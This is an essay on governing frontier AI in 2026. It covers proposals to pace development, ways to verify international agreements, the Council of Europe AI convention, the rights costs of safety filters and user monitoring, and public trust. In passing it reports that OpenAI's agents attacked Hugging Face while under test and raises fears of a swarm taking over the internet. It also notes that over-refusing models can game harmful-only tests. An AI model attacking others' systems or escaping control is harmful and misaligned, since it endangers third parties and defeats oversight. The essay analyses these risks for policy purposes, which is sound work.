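On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments could fund such tools without first agreeing whether to slow down.

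Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies and democratic governments agree on standards and limits, and that those governments then seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

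In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training.
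- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments and does not commit to them permanently. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. During the 14 days, Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make later models more capable. This may be the hardest rule to verify, because the same coding agent can do both kinds of work on the same servers and a checker would have to judge what each task was for.

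On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safeguards improve. They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, they did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

The 22 leaders who issued September's call for control wanted UN members to explore an international institution. The institution would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, according to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland. Altman and Pachocki have called for a stronger body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.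 Amodei's advice to the UN Security Council included narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

An institution that can only convene states could use rough thresholds, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. One that can halt a training run would need thresholds precise enough to hold up in a dispute with a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The convening body could start years earlier, and its meetings would show which measures the states trusted.

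### Pause, pace or neither

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to keep control of a system much more capable than people, and that a failure might be permanent. Thresholds also assume that testers will recognise the danger in time. A halt would be easier to verify, because inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was running a very large training job, not judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough.

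Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries that authoritarian states would build the technology first, does not want to lose its benefits and thinks that developers can build it safely. A long halt would also become harder to police unless it covered research as well as training, because people would keep finding more efficient methods and anyone cheating would need fewer chips each year.

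Under conditional pacing, development continues but slows or stops where safeguards lag behind. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to reveal much about alignment. Researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The weak point is that somebody has to decide when safeguards have caught up, probably while customers and investors are waiting. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but regards even Anthropic's best practices as "woefully inadequate". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This admission from a leading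 developer supports slowing down in general, but doesn't favour a halt over pacing.

The first objections to both are that benefits such as new medicines would arrive later and that a country would give an advantage to any rival that ignored the limit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised another when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies get regulators to serve the companies' interests at the public's expense. A leading developer could gain from a limit that froze the current ranking or from tests that a newcomer couldn't afford. Companies also lose less by slowing down together than by slowing down alone, and rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

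Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026) thinks regulation can improve the industry's incentives, but notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

Parts of the plan do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. It exempts companies far from the frontier and would put outside evaluators inside Anthropic's offices. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both. But the details could still favour incumbents, especially the choice of threshold and the licensing of testers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had already passed a level when it became the limit, a company catching up would face a barrier they never faced. Governments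 could reduce this risk by setting the levels themselves, applying them to models that companies already use internally, and paying for a newcomer's first test.

### Five ways to check

No single method can show that a rival state is complying with an AI agreement, so researchers generally propose combining several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches. These range from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved.

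| Method | What it reveals | What it exposes | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state or company admits to | Progress and plans, to competitors | In use voluntarily; mostly unchecked |
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Who could carry out a large training run, and where | Military sites and supply chains | Export records and satellite images exist; no shared register |
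| Inspections | Whether equipment, records and practices match the declaration | Trade secrets, and security weaknesses | Invited evaluators work in a few companies; none between rival states |
| Protected analysis of workloads | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Ideally only a yes or no; code and weights if the protection fails | Research and prototypes |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false records | The person who reports, and possibly unrelated secrets | Legal channels in some countries; none designed for a treaty |

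Declarations come first because every other method checks something against them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. 机器之心 noticed that Anthropic's December chart of pretraining scores also included three unreleased models from August, September and November. Competitors learned how far ahead Anthropic was, but outsiders still could not confirm the figures.

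Chips are fairly simple to count. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A site with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 290 days. Newer chips shorten both times. The larger site would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or a grid operator. The smaller site would be easier to hide, but inspectors would have ten times as long to find it.

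An opening inventory would miss some chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Amodei supports an American Chip Security bill, which would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips. That would help with new chips, though China is unlikely to trust a device that reports to an American company. Nobody could tell from a chip's location what it is computing, either.

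Inspection can answer that question, and the best current evidence on inspection comes from METR, whose evaluators had unusually deep access when they studied how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained uncertain how to combine it. Chinese inspectors in San Francisco or American inspectors in Hangzhou would face far more secrecy than these friendly evaluators did inside a willing company.

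Protected analysis of workloads is an attempt to check training runs without revealing their secrets. A developer would save regular snapshots of a training run and lock them with a mathematical fingerprint so that it couldn't alter them later. Inspectors would pick stretches of the run at random and have a sealed computer, examined by both sides, repeat them. The computer would report only whether the results matched. If a developer had falsified 1% of the stretches and inspectors repeated 300, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. However, both governments would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the computer, and the method only covers chips that inspectors know about.

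Inspectors may have to rely on insiders to find undeclared chips. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and electricity suppliers, and any of them could report it. An Iranian opposition group, for example, publicly revealed the secret nuclear site at Natanz in 2002. But a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret military project to a foreign inspectorate would risk a long prison sentence, so an agreement would have to require each state to protect such reports in its own law. Inspectors should still check a tip before accepting it, because a rival could plant a false one.

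### How much detection is enough?

Verification doesn't have to catch every breach. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a secret breach is worth 10 to a state, in whatever units it cares about. If the other side detects it, the state loses that gain and suffers a further cost of 40, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of chip imports. With a detection chance of p, the expected value of cheating is

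10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p.

This is negative when p is above 20%. An inspectorate that missed three breaches in four would therefore still deter this state.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed values. A government that expected a decisive military lead might value the breach at 360, and deterring it would take a detection chance above 360 / (360 + 40) = 90%. This is a serious problem for limits on the most powerful systems, because the gain from successful cheating grows as AI improves. The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If there is only a 50% chance that other governments will act on what they find, the required detection chance in the original example doubles to 40%.

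A check can also accuse innocent parties. Suppose one of 50 declared data centres is cheating, and a check catches 90% of cheating sites but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it will flag 0.9 cheating sites and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 honest ones, so only about 27% of the alarms (0.9 / 3.35) are real.

Imposing sanctions on that basis would be a mistake, but a second check on the flagged sites makes the alarms much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it leaves on average 0.81 cheating sites and about 0.12 honest ones, so about 87% of the remaining alarms are real. Together the two checks catch 81% of cheats, still far above the 20% needed in the first example. In practice, an unusual but legal workload might well set off both checks, so the second should use a different method, such as a site visit after a remote reading.

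Punishing states over false alarms would also weaken deterrence. If honest states had a 5% chance of suffering the loss of 40, their expected loss would be 2, and the detection chance needed to deter cheating would rise from 20% to 24%.

### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of an international AI inspectorate often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison works best for physical inputs. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, just as only a few states can enrich uranium on a large scale. Both chips and uranium end up in large facilities that inspectors can count and visit.

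The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure stays stable, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls each year as software improves. Ordinary businesses also use the same chips for harmless work, and once a model exists, a thief can carry it away on a few drives that emit no radiation to detect. Chip accounting can therefore give warning of a large new training run, but it is much less useful against a stolen or downloaded model.

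Until 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in undeclared ones, some of them at the same complex. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and more information in the countries that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake of leaving secret ones unchecked.

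The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, need not accept them. An AI agreement would instead have to begin with the countries that already have the most powerful systems, so arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer model. Under the New START treaty, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. Protected analysis of workloads would similarly let inspectors check software without exposing its confidential details.

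New START also shows how easily inspections can lapse. The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Six years without inspections would cover several generations of AI models, so states in an AI agreement would need some remote checks that continue when inspectors can't travel.

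## Fundamental rights: what the tools protect and what they may endanger

Safety tools can restrict people's rights as well as protect them. Monitoring and incident reporting collect information about people, and safeguards affect what people can ask a model.

Frontier models can affect privacy when they memorise or infer personal details, expression when they refuse requests or filter speech, and equality when they work worse for some groups. A person who loses a job or a benefit because of a model's recommendation may have no effective remedy if nobody can explain the decision. Serious misuse and loss of control over models threaten life and health.

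Human rights treaties bind states, which must respect rights themselves, stop others from violating them and give victims a remedy. Companies owe duties mainly under domestic law, such as data protection and discrimination law. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect rights wherever they operate, but no court enforces the principles. A government that orders a filter therefore has to justify it as its own interference with expression, while a user may have a much weaker claim if a company blocks them on its own initiative.

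### A safeguard that works on average

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 1% of them in a minority language, and gives 1,000 harmful answers. The developer adds a filter that cuts harmful answers to 200, but it works poorly in the minority language and often wrongly blocks innocent requests. A second check, by a model trained on that language, would correct most of these errors but let through 20 more harmful answers a day. Nearly all requests are innocent, so the table treats them all as innocent when counting wrongful blocks.

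| | No filter | Filter | Filter with second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers a day | 1,000 | 200 | 220 |
| Wrongly blocked, majority language | 0 | 9,900 (1%) | 9,900 (1%) |
| Wrongly blocked, minority language | 0 | 1,500 (15%) | 200 (2%) |
| Wrongly blocked, all users | 0 | 1.14% | 1.01% |

Without the second check, speakers of the minority language are 15 times as likely as everyone else to have an innocent request refused. The smaller a group is, the less its treatment affects the average, so a manager who looked only at the totals might reject the check because it barely changes the overall rate of wrongful blocks and allows more harmful answers.

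A right belongs to each person, so a gain for the majority does not by itself justify a loss for the minority. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. States may limit expression and privacy only if the limit has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Treating people differently also requires a good reason, and both the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter name language as a ground of discrimination.

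Whoever must justify the filter would therefore have to explain why the second check wasn't good enough. That would be difficult if the 20 extra answers were insults. If the answers could help someone make a pathogen, the stricter filter might be proportionate until a better check was ready, since the potential victims have rights too.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The main treaty on this subject is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The treaty's duties depend on who is using AI and for what (Council of Europe, 2024).

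| Activity | What a state that joins must do |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| AI used by other private companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Nothing under the convention, though international human rights law still applies |
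| National defence | Nothing; the convention does not cover it |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing in most cases, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

Where the convention applies, states must have measures that protect dignity, equality and privacy and ensure transparency, oversight and accountability. They must provide for repeated assessment of AI's risks to rights, taking account of affected people's views and testing systems before first use where appropriate. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

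States must ensure that people can complain to a competent authority and have enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on AI. These duties extend only as far as a state's existing international obligations require, and they must fit its domestic legal system. In the filter example, if a public hospital's chatbot wrongly refused a patient, the patient would have a fairly clear route to complain. For a customer of a private company's chatbot, the route would depend on how their country had chosen to deal with companies.

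Three signatories have announced their choices. Norway will apply the principles and obligations directly to private actors, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

The exception for testing could matter for frontier developers, since OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. A test that gives agents a route to other people's systems could plausibly interfere with privacy, so a state that had joined the convention would have trouble treating it as exempt research.

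Each state must set up independent domestic oversight. It must also report on its progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the member states discusses problems, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court and gives individuals no international complaint procedure.

The convention is also not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months, so even enough ratifications in November could not have brought it into force by early December.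 Under general treaty law, signatories should avoid defeating its purpose in the meantime, but a wrongly blocked user could not sue under it.

Critics object most to the gaps in how the Council of Europe's AI convention covers companies and security agencies. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear scope makes the law less predictable, a more serious problem because the private sector develops so much AI. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the wording of the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about effective enforcement. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft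 AI Treaty*.

The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues that the treaty's scope makes sense only in the context of its negotiation (Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The countries involved, including the United States, had very different laws on private companies, and some would probably not have accepted a stricter text. So far, though, the United States, home to most frontier developers, has signed the looser text but not ratified it.

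### How a HUDERIA assessment works

The Council of Europe has also published a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, called HUDERIA. Its governments approved the general method in February 2025 and detailed materials for the opening analysis a year later. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four parts, which a developer could apply to the filter like this:

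1. **Analyse the context.** The team identifies who will use the chatbot, what they use it for and how well the training data covers their languages. It also asks "zero questions", such as whether AI is the right solution at all and whether its effects will be equitable.
2. **Consult the people affected.** Speakers of the minority language might explain that the filter blocks ordinary words for medicines.
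3. **Assess the impact.** The team considers how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely it is.
4. **Plan a response.** The team might add the second check, give users a way to appeal and review the results regularly.

HUDERIA is useful here because it covers a group's "exposure", the share of its members whom a system harms. Measuring exposure reveals the 15% that the overall average hides. The method also accounts for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, so a team can't dismiss a problem merely because the group is small.

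However, HUDERIA has no legal force, and users may adopt only parts of it. It leaves the team or the authorities to decide how to combine the four measures, so two teams could reach different conclusions from the same facts. It also suits a hospital chatbot better than a frontier model that people use for thousands of purposes. A developer could still use it to assess a safeguard, because a safeguard has a defined purpose even when the model doesn't.

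### Must frontier developers assess risks to rights?

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its treatment of fundamental rights depends on how it defines "systemic risk". The definition can include negative effects on those rights, but only if the risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are serious, but much weaker models can cause them too, so they may not meet the definition.

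This caused a dispute while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice. From the start, the draft had separated the main risks from a secondary group. In the third draft, of March 2025, this secondary group, which included risks to fundamental rights, went from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The drafters reasoned that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with these risks better.

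*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes gaps in how EU laws protect fundamental rights from risks in AI models. Most of the AI Act's rights protections apply to finished systems, such as hiring software, and not to the models inside them. A company that builds such a system often can't correct a bias in someone else's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act has no duties specific to fundamental rights. Data protection law can apply to models, but regulators still decide case by case whether it covers a given one.

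CDT also argues that these harms are related to advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that more capable models don't automatically discriminate less, though it doesn't show that only frontier models have the problem.

The final code, of July 2025, dropped the word "optional" but kept much of the discretion. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks:

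- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include risks to expression, non-discrimination and privacy. They then decide which of these are systemic. One essential criterion is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

So a company must consider rights but may conclude that a particular risk to them needs no full assessment. With the language filter, it could list discrimination, observe that older chatbots made the same mistake, and assess the risk no further. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions and challenge that decision. The drafters can fairly reply that they had to follow the Act's definition and were writing rules for only 5 to 15 companies. If legislators want every frontier developer to assess discrimination,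 the most reliable way is to change the definition.

The code does better after something goes wrong, because its incident-reporting rules treat breaches of fundamental rights law as seriously as harm to health.

Reactions to the final text were mixed. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, said negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But he and other members alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that reduced public transparency and weakened risk assessment. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the code a significant step but objected to closed-door talks with industry during the drafting.

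### What the 2026 declarations name

Governments recognised human rights in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but the two main multilateral declarations on frontier AI from autumn 2026 don't mention them. In September's Call for Control, the leaders wrote that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law", according to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland. International law includes the human rights treaties each state has joined, so the phrase covers rights without naming any. The Paris declaration of November, in the text from the Government of the Netherlands, mentions neither human rights nor international law. Its signatories speak of protecting "citizens, businesses and institutions".

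Most of the governments in Paris could draw on language on rights already agreed in the Framework Convention. Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had signed the convention, and Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU, which had ratified it. Only Bahrain and Sierra Leone had no link to it.

States are still bound by their treaties when a declaration leaves out the words, but the omission affects what officials work on next. The Paris signatories want their common framework to focus on dangerous misuse and loss of control, and someone proposing a test for discrimination could not cite any sentence in the declaration calling for one.

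The joint tests have a similar gap. Institutes have measured performance across languages in some detail, and they have tested privacy with prompts about personal information and tasks in which an agent might leak it. But none of the three network exercises had a category for discrimination. The second exercise found that safeguards were usually weaker outside English, which is a form of unequal protection, but it concentrated on harmful answers that got through rather than innocent requests that a model refused. The third counted wrongly refused tasks as failures alongside ordinary mistakes, so its headline scores would not reveal a filter like the one in the example.

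### Does safety work serve rights or crowd them out?

Safety coordination can serve rights by helping to prevent catastrophes. An engineered pandemic or a long failure of hospitals and power grids would violate the right to life of far more people than a biased filter could. States also have a duty to take reasonable steps against known threats to life. This argument is hard to dispute if the danger is realistic enough to require action.

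The argument also holds only if states need one another to prevent such a disaster. They mostly do, because models and their agents cross borders, although the few countries with frontier developers could do a lot alone.

It is less certain that the existing tools reduce the danger. Joint tests have improved testing methods, and reporting rules should reveal some problems earlier, but nobody has shown that either has prevented a catastrophe. This lack of proof is a weak objection to a precaution against something rare. But it does mean that a government can't justify an intrusion by the size of the possible disaster alone, because the intrusion also has to make that disaster noticeably less likely.

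Finally, the argument holds only if the tools work without causing or hiding too many other rights violations. Critics of the focus on catastrophe think it fails this condition. They can point to the four risks in the EU code, the wording of the Paris declaration, and the decision to leave bias and privacy out of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They argue that attention and expert time are limited, so focusing on hypothetical victims takes both away from people whom AI harms today.

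Those examples show that the official lists have narrowed, but not that the work on rights would otherwise have happened in the same institutions. Some specialisation is sensible, because data protection authorities, equality bodies and courts already deal with discrimination and privacy, while very few organisations can test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. But CDT's analysis shows that existing laws often apply only to the finished product, and specialisation fails if each institution assumes another is checking the model.

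The institutes could close part of the gap with little extra work, because they already have prompts in ten languages and people who can judge the answers. They could add a few hundred harmless requests in each language and publish how often a model refuses them. This would also improve safety testing, because a model that refuses almost everything can get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

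### Monitoring users to detect misuse

The EU code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Monitoring can catch someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions. It also means that software, and sometimes people, read conversations about illness, debt or politics.

Most of the people flagged by a monitor for serious misuse are likely to be innocent, because such misuse is rare. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them are serious attempts at misuse. A monitor that catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations would flag 990 attempts and about 100,000 innocent conversations. Staff who read every flagged conversation would invade the privacy of about 100 innocent people for every real attempt.

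An automated second check that kept 90% of the real attempts and cleared 99% of the innocent conversations would leave staff about 1,900 to read, nearly half of them real attempts. The company would miss another 99 attempts a day, which might be unacceptable for biological weapons but reasonable for petty fraud. A proportionate system would therefore reserve the broadest monitoring for the most serious dangers, delete cleared conversations quickly and let users challenge a ban.

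The risk grows when a company passes a flagged conversation to a government or another developer. A person wrongly suspected in one country can then come under suspicion in others, and may never learn of it. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. An agreement to share information about suspected misuse could fail for the same reason unless it gives foreigners a way to have errors corrected.

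### Secret results and personal data in incident reports

People can't contest a safeguard if they don't know how it affects them, and the code gives them limited help in finding out. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CDT criticised similar wording in the third draft for making secrecy the default.

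Some secrecy protects the public. If a developer published a table showing that jailbreaks work best in one language, attackers would know which language to use, so the developer has good reason to fix the weakness first. Developers could routinely publish how often innocent requests are refused in each language, because that would help attackers much less.

The code also offers some protection to independent evaluators who get access to a model after its release. A company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they meet certain conditions, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could test for discrimination even when the company hasn't.

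Incident reports can have the opposite problem of revealing too much about individuals. Under the code, a developer reports the harm and the "victim or affected group", and later analyses the causes, including the inputs that led to the incident. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, those inputs could be very private messages. The developer must keep the relevant information for at least five years. It must also redact reports as far as other EU law requires, but a foreign authority that received a copy might have weaker privacy rules.

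A foreign government seldom needs a victim's name to protect its own systems. The developer could keep identities in a separate file and tell other countries only which model was involved, the chain of events and the type of harm. It should not destroy the names, since victims may need compensation. The code's reporting rules don't require a developer to tell victims that it has reported their case. European data protection law requires companies to inform people of a personal data breach that puts them at high risk, and a similar duty for serious AI incidents would help victims to seek a remedy.

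### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know that a company has hidden a problem, and reporting it is an exercise of free expression. Luxembourg's courts fined Raphaël Halet for giving a journalist confidential tax documents from his employer, PwC, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour. It weighed the public interest in the documents against the damage to PwC and its clients. An AI employee who leaked working instructions for a weapon would have a much weaker case than one who revealed that a company had ignored its own test results.

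Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. The code also mentions telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year. These are examples of good practice, so employees have to rely on national laws and the EU's whistleblower directive for firmer protection.

Both the code and the Paris declaration refer to concerns about "systemic risks". If an engineer reported that a filter was blocking one language community, the company, or even the authority, might not regard this as systemic. Governments could avoid the problem by protecting anyone who reports a reasonable belief that a frontier developer has broken the law or seriously endangered people's rights.

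Whistleblowers have even less protection when they report across borders. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office in Brussels, but if the company fires them, they will probably have to rely on American law to get their job back. Countries that accept reports from foreign employees should therefore agree to treat a report to a partner's authority like a report to their own.

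### People in countries with no seat

The people with the weakest remedies are often those whose governments had no part in writing the rules. Besides its own members, the Council of Europe lists eleven non-European states, counting the Holy See, that helped draft the convention or observed the drafting. None is African. A country that took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

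The commitments of those who have joined also don't reach very far. The EU's declaration covers companies that sell or use AI systems "in the European Union". A developer could satisfy the EU by correcting its filter for European users, but still block Swahili speakers in Kenya by leaving the filter unchanged there.

Kenya could act under its own laws. In April 2025 its High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta over Facebook posts that had allegedly fuelled violence in Ethiopia. But a win in Nairobi may achieve little if the company keeps its money and records in California and an American court won't enforce the judgment. The Paris signatories recognised the need to clarify responsibility for large-scale cross-border damage, but a wrongly blocked user loses little, and few people would hire a foreign lawyer over it.

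A local contact would help more in such cases. The AI Act already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU whom authorities can contact. If a small country required the same, a company might leave its market. Companies would find it harder to leave a group of countries, such as the African Union's members. The group could require one representative to take complaints in the region's main languages and answer them by a fixed deadline.

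## Public trust: whether international oversight earns it

Most people cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they have to decide whether to rely on it and on whoever oversees it. Officials often present international oversight as a way to earn public trust. After NAAIMES met in Seoul in 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that whether people trust and adopt AI depends on a shared understanding of why these systems behave as they do. This statement combines several claims, and the evidence for some of them is weak.

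### Trust, and whether AI deserves it

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on AI and its overseers, and trustworthiness is whether AI and its overseers deserve it. Acceptance means approving of AI's use, perhaps by someone else, and use means actually using it. A nurse may use a hospital's AI system every day because the job requires it, yet trust it very little.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 58% considered them trustworthy and 72% at least moderately accepted their use. The 58% were expressing an opinion, and testing is needed to find out whether they are right.

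In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. She thinks that simply trying to increase trust is a mistake. People also need to withhold trust from those who don't deserve it, as the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff failed to do. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she applied this to inspection, arguing that an audit should affect trust only by showing people who deserves it.

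Suppose two medical chatbots each handle a million conversations a year. Chatbot A gives one dangerous answer per 1,000 conversations, and Chatbot B gives five. An international body then introduces a safety certificate, but neither developer changes its product.

| | Conversations with A | Conversations with B | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 |
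| Both get one, and use grows by half | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1,500 + 7,500 = 9,000 |
| Only A gets one, and half of B's users switch | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 1,500 + 2,500 = 4,000 |

If both chatbots get the certificate, people trust and use them more although neither has become safer, so users receive 3,000 more dangerous answers. They also receive more good answers, so the extra use may still be worthwhile. If B fails, users receive 2,000 fewer dangerous answers, because the certificate lets them see which chatbot is safer.

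People also have to judge the overseers. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill points out that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, because every guarantee eventually rests on trust. NAAIMES's members have given some evidence of honesty by publishing their mistakes, such as Singapore's corrected maths score. Their reliability is harder to judge, since most of them can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

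### Whom people trust

Pollsters have asked separately about trust in AI, companies, governments and international bodies. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* covers companies and people's own governments. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about the EU, the United States and China, and Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA, summarises the figures for all three. Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* describes a Rockefeller Foundation poll that included the United Nations.

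| Trust in | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 46% are willing to trust them | University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries |
| Companies that use AI | 48% trust them to keep personal data safe | Ipsos, 30 countries |
| Own government | 54% trust it to regulate AI responsibly | Ipsos, 30 countries |
| The EU, the United States and China | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% trust them to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, 25 countries |
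| The United Nations | 58% trust it in general | Rockefeller Foundation, over 35,000 adults |

These questions are too different to support a ranking. The United Nations figure isn't about AI, so it is weak evidence that people would trust a UN body to oversee frontier models.

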